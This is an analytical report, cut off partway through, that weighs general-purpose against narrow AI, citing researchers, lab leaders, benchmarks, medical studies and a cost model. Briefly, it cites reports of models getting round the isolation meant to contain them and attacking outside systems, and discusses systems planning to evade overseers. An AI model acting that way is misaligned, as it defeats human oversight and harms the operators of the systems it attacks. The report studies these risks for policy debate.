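# General-purpose AI or narrow specialised models: should labs hold back generality until safety research catches up?

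## What is the choice, and who argues for each side?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can build a model for one job or for many. A narrow model, also called a specialised model, is capable in a single bounded domain and of little use outside it. For example, AlphaFold, from the company Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes that proteins fold into. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of unrelated tasks, or its developer can adapt it to do them. ChatGPT, from the company OpenAI, is one system that writes code, analyses images and explains contract law.

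The largest AI companies put most of their effort into general-purpose models, and several openly aim to build systems that match or outdo people at nearly every kind of mental work. Their critics want them to hold generality back until researchers know how to control general systems, and to build narrow models in the meantime, such as one for proteins, another for driving and another for weather forecasts. Some researchers would allow general systems but would not let them act on their own. Others, including the heads of two leading companies, would let general systems act but would slow their improvement.

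### Narrow, general-purpose, agent, AGI

Narrow and general-purpose AI differ partly in how well people can predict what they can do. Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, compares narrow AI with ordinary software in *Keep the Future Human*. A strong chess program may find moves that no person could foresee, but it will only play chess. Even the makers of a general-purpose model are unsure what it can do. To predict text well, a model has to learn many of the skills used to write it. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and it turned out to have abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. For this reason, Aguirre rejects the claim that language models are narrow because they only predict words.

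Generality comes in degrees, and some tasks that seem narrow require broad knowledge. A driverless car, for example, needs to know a good deal about the world before it is reliable enough for public roads.

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. A driverless car, for example, steers, brakes and waits at lights to reach the destination its passenger names. Agents can be narrow, like the car, or general. Tool AI, by contrast, usually means a system that answers questions or performs a bounded job for a person and pursues no goals of its own.

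Artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but writers set very different thresholds for it. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, uses the definition given by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind: AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least at human level. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses the term for systems "generally smarter than humans". Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and he grants that no single human has such intelligence. He also mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion.

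A rule against building AGI would therefore start to restrict labs much sooner under Legg's definition than under Aguirre's. Because the definitions differ, there is also no agreed example of AGI to list alongside AlphaFold, ChatGPT and the driverless car. Aguirre's March 2025 table of AI types gives "no current examples" for full AGI. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI far more capable than people across most domains.

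### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre thinks the phrase "human level" confuses more than it explains, because people's abilities differ enormously and a machine may be far better than people at one task and far worse at another. He instead rates a system on three dimensions. Autonomy is how much the system does without a person's input or oversight. Generality is the breadth of tasks it can handle and how well it adapts to new ones. Intelligence is its competence at cognitive tasks, however few or many it can do.

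Four familiar systems differ considerably under Aguirre's definitions. He discusses the first three. Coding agents spread mostly after he wrote, so this report applies his definitions to them in their row.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go program (AlphaGo) | Chooses its own moves, but only within a game | Very low | Above any human player |
| Driverless car | High on the road | Low | Enough to drive safely in the conditions it knows |
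| Chatbot | Low: it answers, and the user acts | High | From average to expert, depending on the subject |
| Coding agent of 2026 | High once a person has set the task | High, because a general model runs it | Expert at much of programming, uneven elsewhere |

Aguirre worries least about systems that are high on only one dimension. Combining two makes a system more useful and riskier, and he thinks the acute danger begins when a system combines all three. If any one is missing, people keep some control over the system. AlphaGo can beat any human at Go but can't do anything else, and a chatbot's bad plan has no effect until somebody carries it out. The scheme has exceptions, because a narrow system can still be dangerous within its field. Aguirre himself gives an important example, an expert system for virology, which he says probably belongs under stricter rules even if it is both narrow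 and passive.

The coding agent is the closest of the four to the point where the dimensions meet. A programmer describes a feature, and the agent reads the existing files, writes the change, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. It uses the same sort of general model that powers a chatbot, with added software that lets it act. In early 2025 Aguirre could still describe general systems as mostly passive assistants, which he attributed largely to lack of skill. Small errors compound over long tasks. If each step of a twenty-step task goes right 97 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds only about half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54).

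That description of a passive assistant quickly became outdated. *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026) cites reports from several leading laboratories of models that got round the controls meant to isolate them and then attacked outside computer systems. Aguirre had also warned that the dimensions are not fully independent, because working hard to raise one tends to raise the others. If he is right, a laboratory cannot pick a safe spot on the chart and expect its systems to stay there.

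### Four courses

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set out to build general intelligence. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity; DeepMind's, as Aguirre quotes it, is "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". The argument for pushing on is in the second half of that quote. A narrow system helps in one field, while a general one could help with medicine, engineering and office work, and with problems that nobody had in mind when they built it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects what people can do with AI to far exceed what they could do with steam engines or electricity (*Our principles*, 2026). Aguirre also describes, without sympathy, the commercial argument that a company with a general system can try to sell to every sector at once instead of choosing one.

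Even in 2023, OpenAI wanted to release successively stronger models so that people could learn from the weaker ones while the stakes were still low, rather than build the most powerful system possible and release it all at once. But it held that society neither could nor should stop AGI development forever.

Aguirre, Tegmark and Ralston want to stop short of AGI and put the effort into narrow systems and other tools that people can control. They claim that these can provide most of what people want from AI. Aguirre argues that the way to speed up medicine is to give better instruments to the biologists and chemists it already has. AlphaFold took roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Aguirre admits that cures would come later this way and that the delay would be a real loss, but he thinks it is worth accepting because society could still collect the benefits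 afterwards, which it could not do if it lost control of its machines.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He would treat it like a drug awaiting approval, so the developer would first have to show, with numbers, that it is safe. Jet engines have to fail less than 0.0001 per cent of the time per hour of operation, and Tegmark wants the same kind of guarantee for AGI. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, appeals to the people who build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, to stop that work. He thinks AI will save lives, and he names AlphaFold and self-driving cars as ways to do this without general superintelligence.

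"Narrow" is a loose label for what these three want, since a laboratory could follow Tegmark's or Aguirre's advice and still sell a chatbot. Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals, however broad its abilities. Aguirre explicitly includes general-purpose models of roughly human ability, combined with narrow ones and kept under guaranteed control.

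Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the most cited researchers in AI, would keep generality and give up agency. He argues that a system with broad knowledge that only explained and predicted could still be very useful to scientists, and that without goals it would be less likely to work against its users. Aguirre similarly expects a great deal from general "oracles", systems that answer questions and leave any action to people, though he suspects that a very capable one would not be hard to turn into an agent.

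The last course is to build general agents at a controlled pace, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, endorsed in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He wants companies to slow the growth in capability so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. This course assumes that developers can reduce the danger, a premise Amodei (2026) defends in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the probability of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and inspect their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

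Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reached a similar position in November. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), they call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's summary, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they want these limits because even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues exactly what its developers and users intend, could slip beyond human control. Under their proposal, a laboratory would pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested a similar idea, a collective agreement to limit how much frontier capability could grow in a year.

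So OpenAI falls under two of the four courses. Its goal has not changed since 2023, but the 2026 proposals attach conditions to pursuing it. Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction, at least in words. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that its head, Demis Hassabis, expressed support for Amodei's call. The advocates of pacing are therefore closer to the old ambition than to the advocates of stopping. Amodei and Altman disagree with Aguirre about where AI development should head in the coming years, and about whether careful work by the companies can make that development safe.

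There are reasons to treat their assurances with caution. Both men run companies that sell general models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will go well if everybody does their job. The Tribune, in *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, cites the Washington Post's observation that both companies kept releasing advanced models after their leaders had called for a slowdown. However, OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

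### Those who reject the question

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the whole debate rests on a mistaken picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform an economy but does so over decades and under human direction. They see generality as a ladder that computing has climbed since it began, with each rung reducing the effort needed to make a computer do a new task. Machine learning was one rung, because it let programmers supply examples of a task instead of working out its logic. On this view, no particular rung marks the arrival of AGI, and halting at any of them would be arbitrary. They also expect the usual economic test for AGI, the ability to do all economically valuable work, to move further away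 as machines advance, because people will move to tasks that machines do not yet do.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Aguirre and Tegmark about whether people can limit the power of highly capable AI systems, meaning their ability to change the world around them. Both sides accept that AI capabilities may keep rising indefinitely. Those who worry about superintelligence fear that more capable systems will acquire more power and that people will then lose control. They doubt that anyone could keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they focus on its goals or try to prevent it from being built. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can withhold that power. Audits, monitoring, restricted access rights and automatic cut-outs already limit what other dangerous machinery can do, and regulators can adapt such measures sector by sector. They argue that drastic steps against a superintelligence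 that never comes would make matters much worse.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on their belief that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when organisations put it to use, and much less while laboratories develop it. The incidents Ralston cites are hard to reconcile with that belief, because a model that gets out of an isolated environment can do damage before anyone has decided to deploy it. Altman drew the same lesson in September 2026, according to the Free Press Journal article *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said that older safety frameworks dealt mainly with the release of finished models, and that attention now has to shift to what happens during development. The incidents do not refute the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Stricter isolation and tighter access rights are the kind of remedy they recommend, and they would say that the laboratories had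 failed to apply it.

In their position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI is too contested a term to be a good aim for a scientific field, and that researchers should set themselves specific goals whose worth people can discuss. They object to AGI as a goal but do not address forecasts about it. Their proposal concerns what researchers aim for and would not take any model off the market.

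### Three meanings of "stop"

General-purpose models are already in use. A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, most of them infrequently. A call to stop can therefore mean that laboratories should never build some further kind of system, such as superintelligence, that they should freeze general models at today's level and let people go on using them, or that they should withdraw the general models people already have.

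None of the advocates here asks for systems already in use to be withdrawn. Aguirre thinks this would be a poor plan because rolling back a system is exceedingly difficult once it is in use, and especially once its level of ability has spread. He therefore argues for drawing the line before a dangerous system exists. Tegmark's national safety standards could in principle keep a particular product off the market, as drug regulators sometimes do, but he wants "full steam ahead" for every tool that meets them.

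Ralston wants laboratories to freeze work on self-improving AI and general superintelligence while the rest of the economy catches up with the models already on sale, whose benefits, he says, are only beginning to spread. The freeze would last until people have worked out whether, and under what conditions, general capabilities can safely advance. Which models a freeze preserves depends on when it starts. In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that tools comparable to the best systems of the day were probably manageable. Ralston wrote twenty months later, and his freeze would preserve much stronger models, including some whose escapes he gives as a reason for stopping.

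Aguirre and Tegmark both argue that labs should not build some forms of AGI until certain conditions are met. Aguirre would keep narrow systems, passive systems and general systems of human ability, but would use legal liability and caps on computation to prevent full AGI and superintelligence. He leaves open that humanity may build them one day, once it has learned how and has collectively decided to. Tegmark would ban both the development and the sale of potentially uncontrollable AGI until a developer can supply the guarantees. He says waiting another couple of decades would be worth it. Bengio would have labs refrain from building agency into AI, while general systems without it could continue to improve.

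Amodei, Altman and Brockman do not mean any of the three. Outlook India notes in *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that Amodei is not calling for a moratorium. Altman has said, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." NDTV Profit reports that he and Brockman do make one conditional promise of the first kind: if the only way to get superintelligence meant giving up human control of the future, OpenAI would choose to go without it. Narayanan and Kapoor would not stop general models in any of these senses, and would regulate what people do with them.

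## Does useful work need a general model?

Aguirre, Tegmark and Ralston claim that people would lose little if laboratories stopped short of AGI. They are right if narrow models can do most useful work, because people would then mainly lose some convenience. The loss would be far greater if much of that work needs a general model. Researchers have compared specialised and general systems in programming, mathematics, laboratory science and medicine, and neither kind performs better in every comparison.

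The word "specialised" causes some of the confusion because it covers two kinds of system. One is a language model adapted to a field. Developers usually pretrain a language model on a very large, broad body of text and other data, then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. A medical model made this way is trained on novels and computer code before it is trained on patients' notes. The other kind is a system like AlphaFold, which learned from data on proteins and cannot write a letter. People who argue for narrow AI tend to cite systems like AlphaFold, but most published comparisons test adapted language models.

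### Why generality can pay

A model that learns many tasks can carry skills from one to another. A model trained only on contracts learns grammar, logic and arithmetic only from the examples in those contracts. Training it on textbooks and computer code as well gives it many more examples of all three, and some of what it learns from them will help with contracts.

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, argue against generality, but they first set out the statistical argument in its favour. It draws on Stein's paradox, a result from the 1950s. Suppose a statistician has one noisy measurement of each of *p* unrelated quantities, where *p* is at least three. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same known variance σ². The obvious course is to take each measurement as the estimate of its own quantity, which gives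 a total expected squared error of *p*σ². It turns out that the statistician does better by multiplying every measurement by the same factor:

1 − (*p* − 2)σ² / (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_p²)

The total expected error is then lower whatever the true values are. If ten quantities all have a true value of zero, the total falls from 10σ² to 2σ². The gain shrinks as the true values move away from zero but never disappears. Because the factor depends on all the measurements, each estimate uses information from the others. By analogy, a system that learns from all the available data can beat a set of systems that each learn from one part. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of an online recommendation platform, which predicts one user's taste better if it also learns from similar users.

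However, the theorem covers only the total error, and the estimate of any single quantity can get worse. So even if the analogy holds, a general model could be better on average over a thousand tasks while a specialist is still better at the one task that a hospital or a bank cares about. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also object that the theorem doesn't account for computing power, and a general learner may need far more of it. Their other objection is that the theorem assumes all the data are safe to pool. In practice, pooling makes it easier to identify the people in the data, and somebody who plants false examples in one part can corrupt the whole. They also point out that scientists have organised into specialised communities.

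A general model also spreads its cost, because the developer pays for one large training run and can then sell the result to lawyers, programmers and teachers, including for tasks nobody planned for. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a related commercial motive, the network effect, by which a product becomes more valuable when it connects to others people already use. They accept that all-in-one products can benefit some users but object that such products give a few companies a lot of market power.

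Another argument comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) reviews seventy years of research and concludes that methods able to exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' own knowledge. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of many researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, with programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving, while the gains from hand-built knowledge level off.

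Sutton's examples don't show that a general model beats a narrow one, since the 1997 chess program could only play chess. He argues for general *methods*, and a lab could follow his advice by training a very large network only on weather records. His essay is better evidence against one kind of specialisation, in which engineers add rules and tricks to a system for one job.

### Programming and mathematics contests

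OpenAI tested that kind of specialisation at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Its report, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), covers three systems. The first, o1, is a general model trained to reason at length before answering. The second, o1-ioi, is o1 with further training on hard programming problems and a procedure designed for the contest. The third, o3, is the general successor to o1 and had no such procedure.

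Engineers split each olympiad problem into its scored subtasks, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. The model also wrote generators that produced 256 random test inputs per subtask. The system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of these inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

At the 2024 olympiad, the specialised system o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs picked at random would have averaged 156, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, which wrote about 1,000 programs per problem. OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation, and o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. o1-ioi passed that threshold only when OpenAI raised the limit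 to 10,000 submissions per problem, which gave it 362.14.

Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, show how much each layer of specialisation added.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on programming | 1807 |
| The same, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| The same, with the full contest procedure | 2214 |
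| o3, early version | 2724 |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points. The next general model, o3, then scored 510 points higher than the specialised o1. The comparison is not like for like, because o3 belongs to a later generation and had more training, and OpenAI did not report what a contest-tuned o3 would have scored. Still, the result suggests that a specialised model's lead can be short. On some hard problems, o3 had also learned a version of the engineers' checking method on its own. It wrote a slow, simple program and compared the answers with those of its fast one.

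Contest procedures may still be the cheapest way for someone without access to the strongest model to catch up. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) similarly combined mass sampling, grouping and ranking. With this method gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad.

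Something similar happened at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. People first translated the problems into formal language. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. They took up to three days on some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

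A year later the company entered Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its general model Gemini. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it solved five of that year's six problems for 35 points. Deep Think read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), Anthropic reported a perfect 42 for its general model Claude Opus 5 in 2026, though it used its own grading protocol.

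Both the 2024 and 2025 systems combined general and specialised elements, so this was not simply a case of a general model overtaking a specialist in twelve months. Luong and Lockhart explain that, for the 2025 contest, DeepMind trained Gemini further on theorem proving, gave it a collection of high-quality solutions and added hints on how to approach olympiad problems. The specialised systems of 2024 included general models. AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with the learning algorithm that had mastered chess and Go, and a fine-tuned Gemini translated about a million informal problems into Lean for it to practise on. AlphaGeometry 2 also used a language model based on Gemini.

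AlphaProof still has one advantage, which is that a computer can confirm the proofs it finds in Lean, whereas a proof in ordinary language may contain a plausible mistake that a person has to spot. DeepMind has continued to work on both approaches partly for this reason. However, Nature Asia (2025), summarising the scientific paper on AlphaProof, mentions that the system has difficulties with hard problems of kinds not found in competitions.

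### Laboratory science and medicine

Most paid work, unlike a contest problem, has no clean answer. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,116 questions based on real work in chemistry, biology and materials science. A typical question includes laboratory evidence, such as a spectrum or a microscope image, and the model has to draw only the conclusions that the evidence supports. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent, and four models specialised in science averaged 25.0 per cent. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9 per cent, and the best specialised model scored 29.0 per cent.

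The averages clearly favour the general models, but they do not isolate the effect of specialisation. All four specialised models come from one family, Intern, and the test compares them with the world's strongest commercial systems. The researchers also work at Alibaba, which makes several of the general models. A better test measures the same model before and after specialisation.

In *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for materials science. They collected 330 problems from current research in fields such as aerospace and nuclear fusion, including some unpublished results. In most of them, the model reads about a study and has to pick out what the researchers found. They then gave further training in materials science to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small, free general model that uses only about three billion of its parameters at a time. Its score rose from 36.7 to 55.4 per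 cent. OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7 per cent, too small a difference for the test to show which is better. The extra training made no visible difference on an older test of textbook knowledge, drawn from an entrance examination, where the small model scored about 95 per cent both before and after.

If other groups can repeat this result, it is good news for anyone who wants cheap specialised models. So far, one team has tested its own model on its own benchmark, which the team says it also used to guide the training. The adapted model did no worse on average than before on general tests, so it was still a general model that had become good at materials science. The result therefore doesn't help people who want narrow models because they are less dangerous.

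Fine-tuning a model for a job can also make it worse at that job. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a general model, Llama-3.1-8B, with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned for medicine. UltraMedical did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist words. The researchers looked inside both models and concluded that fine-tuning had put too much weight on certain components that respond to jargon, rather than reorganising the model's knowledge.

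Two blinded studies of medical advice, both from 2026, reached opposite results about the same specialised product, OpenEvidence, a language model for clinicians that looks up medical sources before it answers. Feng, Patel and colleagues asked 149 practising American physicians to compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them (*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, 2026). The main set contained 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

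Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, gave twenty fictitious patient cases to two specialised systems, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, and to the general-purpose ChatGPT-5 Thinking. Seven German breast cancer specialists ranked the three treatment plans for each patient and put ChatGPT first in 135 of 140 rankings. Its average scores were between 4.2 and 4.4 on a five-point scale, while both specialised systems averaged below 3.

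Answer length may explain part of the contradiction. In the German study, ChatGPT's answers averaged 927 words and OpenEvidence's 322. In the American study, GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4 per cent of its comparisons, and Feng and colleagues found that every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two. Length cannot explain everything, because OpenEvidence also beat Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as its own. The questions also differed. The American study used short queries from daily practice, while the German study used requests for a whole treatment plan, which require the system to weigh many facts about one patient.

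Both studies have weaknesses. OpenEvidence supplied the questions for the American study and sent out the surveys, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it; its lead was smaller among those without one. The German study used few cases and tested versions from late summer 2025. Neither study measured whether patients did better. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) was probably right that nobody had yet shown conclusively that medical models beat general ones in everyday clinical practice, and the newer studies do not settle the question.

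### Where narrow systems lead or suffice

All of these comparisons are between systems that produce text or code, but some of the best-known narrow systems produce something else. AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from the sequence of its building blocks. A weather model predicts the state of the atmosphere hours or days ahead from its present state. A chatbot's high marks in a biology exam are no evidence that it can do either job itself. A general agent can run AlphaFold or a weather model as a tool, but the result still depends on the narrow system.

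In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre stresses that systems which recognise speech, make scientific predictions or play games are often much narrower than chatbots, need far less computation, and outperform people at their tasks. He concedes that their narrowness can leave them with odd weaknesses in unusual cases.

Medical imaging offers some of the firmest evidence that useful work doesn't need a general model, because researchers have measured results in ordinary care. Freudenberg and colleagues cite work by Eisemann and others on Germany's national breast cancer screening programme, covering more than 460,000 mammograms. Screening with AI support found cancer at a rate 17.6 per cent higher than standard screening by experts. By the end of 2025 the American drug regulator had cleared 1,357 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them in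 radiology.

Driverless cars fit the pattern less well, because their one job takes broad knowledge. A product can therefore have a narrow use and still need broad training. Labs that plan to rely on narrow systems may still need general research to build some of the useful ones.

The tasks at which narrow models have clearly succeeded have an unambiguous test of success, and either plenty of recorded examples to learn from or a way to generate more. A Go program wins or loses, a computer accepts or rejects a proof in Lean, and a weather forecast can be checked against the next day's weather. Much other work has neither the examples nor the test. For instance, there is no archive of millions of decisions about whether to merge two departments, and people would disagree about which decisions were good.

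General models often do better with a narrower job. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of ten leading models as agents, first in set-ups each made for one domain and then in a single general set-up. Most models scored 10 to 30 per cent lower in the general set-up than in the specialised ones. The drop exceeded 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on reasoning tasks. A company that buys a general model may therefore get more from it by limiting each copy to one kind of work.

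No general model is best at everything either. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* found in the summer of 2026 that Claude Fable 5 led a test of changes to large software projects, with 80.0 per cent against 64.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Sol led on long command-line tasks. A router, software that sends each request to the most suitable model, needed only those two to do as well as picking the best model every time. Buyers already assemble something like a portfolio, a set of models that together cover many tasks, but the models in it are general ones.

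### What a portfolio of narrow models would cost

Price can matter as much as quality, and a worked example shows how. The figures are invented round numbers for illustration. A general model costs $1 billion to build and 2 cents per query. A specialised model costs $5 million to build and 0.2 cents per query, but it covers only one task. Suppose both do the work equally well, and people need *N* different tasks, each with *q* queries over the life of the models. In dollars:

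General model: 1,000,000,000 + 0.02*qN*

Portfolio: *N* × (5,000,000 + 0.002*q*)

Each query costs 1.8 cents less on a specialised model, so the portfolio is cheaper as long as *N* × (5,000,000 − 0.018*q*) is below $1 billion. At 100 million queries per task, each specialised model saves $1.8 million in running costs. This reduces its net cost from $5 million to $3.2 million, and the portfolio is cheaper for up to 312 tasks. At a billion queries per task, each specialised model saves $18 million, more than it cost to build, so the portfolio is cheaper for any number of tasks.

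| Queries per task | Running cost saved per task | Building cost minus saving | Portfolio is cheaper for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $18,000 | $4.98 million | up to about 200 tasks |
| 100 million | $1.8 million | $3.2 million | up to about 312 tasks |
| 250 million | $4.5 million | $0.5 million | up to about 2,000 tasks |
| 1 billion | $18 million | −$13 million | any number |

At the invented prices, a specialised model pays for itself once it has handled about 278 million queries, so it makes sense to use specialised models for frequent work and a general one for rare work. Sorting a bank's payments or reading dates off invoices could easily justify a small model of its own, even when a larger agent handles the rest of the job, but a question that three people ask each year could not. Feng and colleagues report that physicians send OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day,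 or over 365 million a year. At those prices, a specialised model for that task would pay for itself within the first year.

Once a general model exists, the $1 billion has already been spent, and a company only has to ask whether a given task has enough queries to repay the $5 million cost of a specialist. Below 278 million queries, the general model is cheaper. The cost of holding generality back therefore depends on whether existing models stay available. If laboratories froze general models at today's level, people could still use them for rare tasks and build specialists for frequent ones. A portfolio of specialists would have to cover every task only if existing models were withdrawn, and none of the advocates of narrow AI asks for that.

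The example favours the portfolio in some ways. Many specialised models start from a general one that somebody else has paid for, as the materials science model did. If the portfolio's cost included $200 million for a shared starting point, its limit at 100 million queries would fall from 312 tasks to 250. The example also assumes that people know in advance which tasks they will need. A general model can attempt a new task immediately, while somebody has to collect data and train a specialist first. But the invented prices are for models of equal quality, and a specialist that does its task better may be worth building well below the threshold.

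### Office work, science and drugs

Office work is the strongest case for a general model. In one day an employee may answer a complaint, repair a spreadsheet, check a clause in a contract and summarise a meeting. Many of these tasks are too rare to justify a model of their own, and several draw on the same background knowledge. Aguirre does not really dispute this, since his plan keeps general models of roughly human ability. For harder jobs he suggests composite systems, in which several AI components, none of them close to AGI by itself, work with ordinary software in ways that people can follow. Those who oppose holding back generality reply that an assistant much more capable than a human could take over whole projects. So for office work the two camps mostly disagree about how much further generality should go.

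In science, narrow systems have had real successes, and general models are on the rise. When DeepMind announced its two specialised systems in 2024, it described AGI with advanced mathematical reasoning as a potential way to open new frontiers in science and technology, and regarded the two systems as progress towards it. Within a year, its general model beat their score. Aguirre would still rather give scientists better instruments. In the evaluation by Han and colleagues, the best model got a little over half of the laboratory questions right, and letting models search the web and run code raised the best score only to 56.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that, with the question format held constant, general models did worst on problems that connect different scales, such as relating the arrangement of fibres to the strength of a finished part, scoring 8.7 points lower than on problems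 at a single scale. A sceptic can argue that general models are not yet reliable at the broad reasoning that is supposed to justify them. A supporter can answer that this is a reason to improve them, because no collection of single-purpose tools will connect those scales unaided.

Medicine is where the promises are largest and the evidence is hardest to interpret. Developing a drug involves choosing a biological target, finding a molecule that acts on it, making the molecule, checking that it is safe and testing it in patients. AlphaFold helps with the shapes of proteins, and other narrow models can help wherever there are good data and a clear test, although some biological models could also help people who want to do harm. Aguirre thinks researchers with such tools can connect the stages themselves. OpenAI and DeepMind think that connecting them is a large part of what slows medicine down,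 and that a system that understood every stage could do it faster. A better protein model will not settle this disagreement, because it doesn't change the choice of target or the clinical trials. A general model that plans experiments well may not settle it either, if patients still have to take the drug for two years before anyone knows whether it works. How much later cures would come under Aguirre's approach depends on which stage slows development most.

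## Are narrow systems easier to control?

Advocates of narrow AI would accept slower progress because they believe people can control narrow systems. They give three reasons. First, people can specify exactly what a bounded task requires and test whether a system does it. Second, a system with a small range of outputs can do only limited damage when it goes wrong. Third, a system that has no information about people, computers or its own situation cannot plan to evade its overseers. Researchers have measured some of the testing benefits, but the claim about planning rests almost entirely on argument.

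### Specifying and testing a task

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) takes its examples from policing, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. Suppose a police force wants a program that decides whether two photographs show the same person. The developers have to define a match before they start, and they need many pairs of photographs for which they know the answer. Training then reduces the gap between the program's answers and the known ones, so the developers measure its errors from the beginning. They can count the false matches, compare their rates across ethnic groups, and change the training data if one group fares worse. When another force buys a program for the same task, much of what researchers learned about the earlier one still applies.

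When a general model summarises witness statements, its developers have nothing comparable to count. A statement has many acceptable summaries, and a summary with no false sentences can still mislead by leaving out the detail that clears a suspect. The model can also write a convincing explanation of its summary that has little to do with how it produced it. An officer who wants to check the summary has to read the whole statement, which the police force bought the model to avoid.

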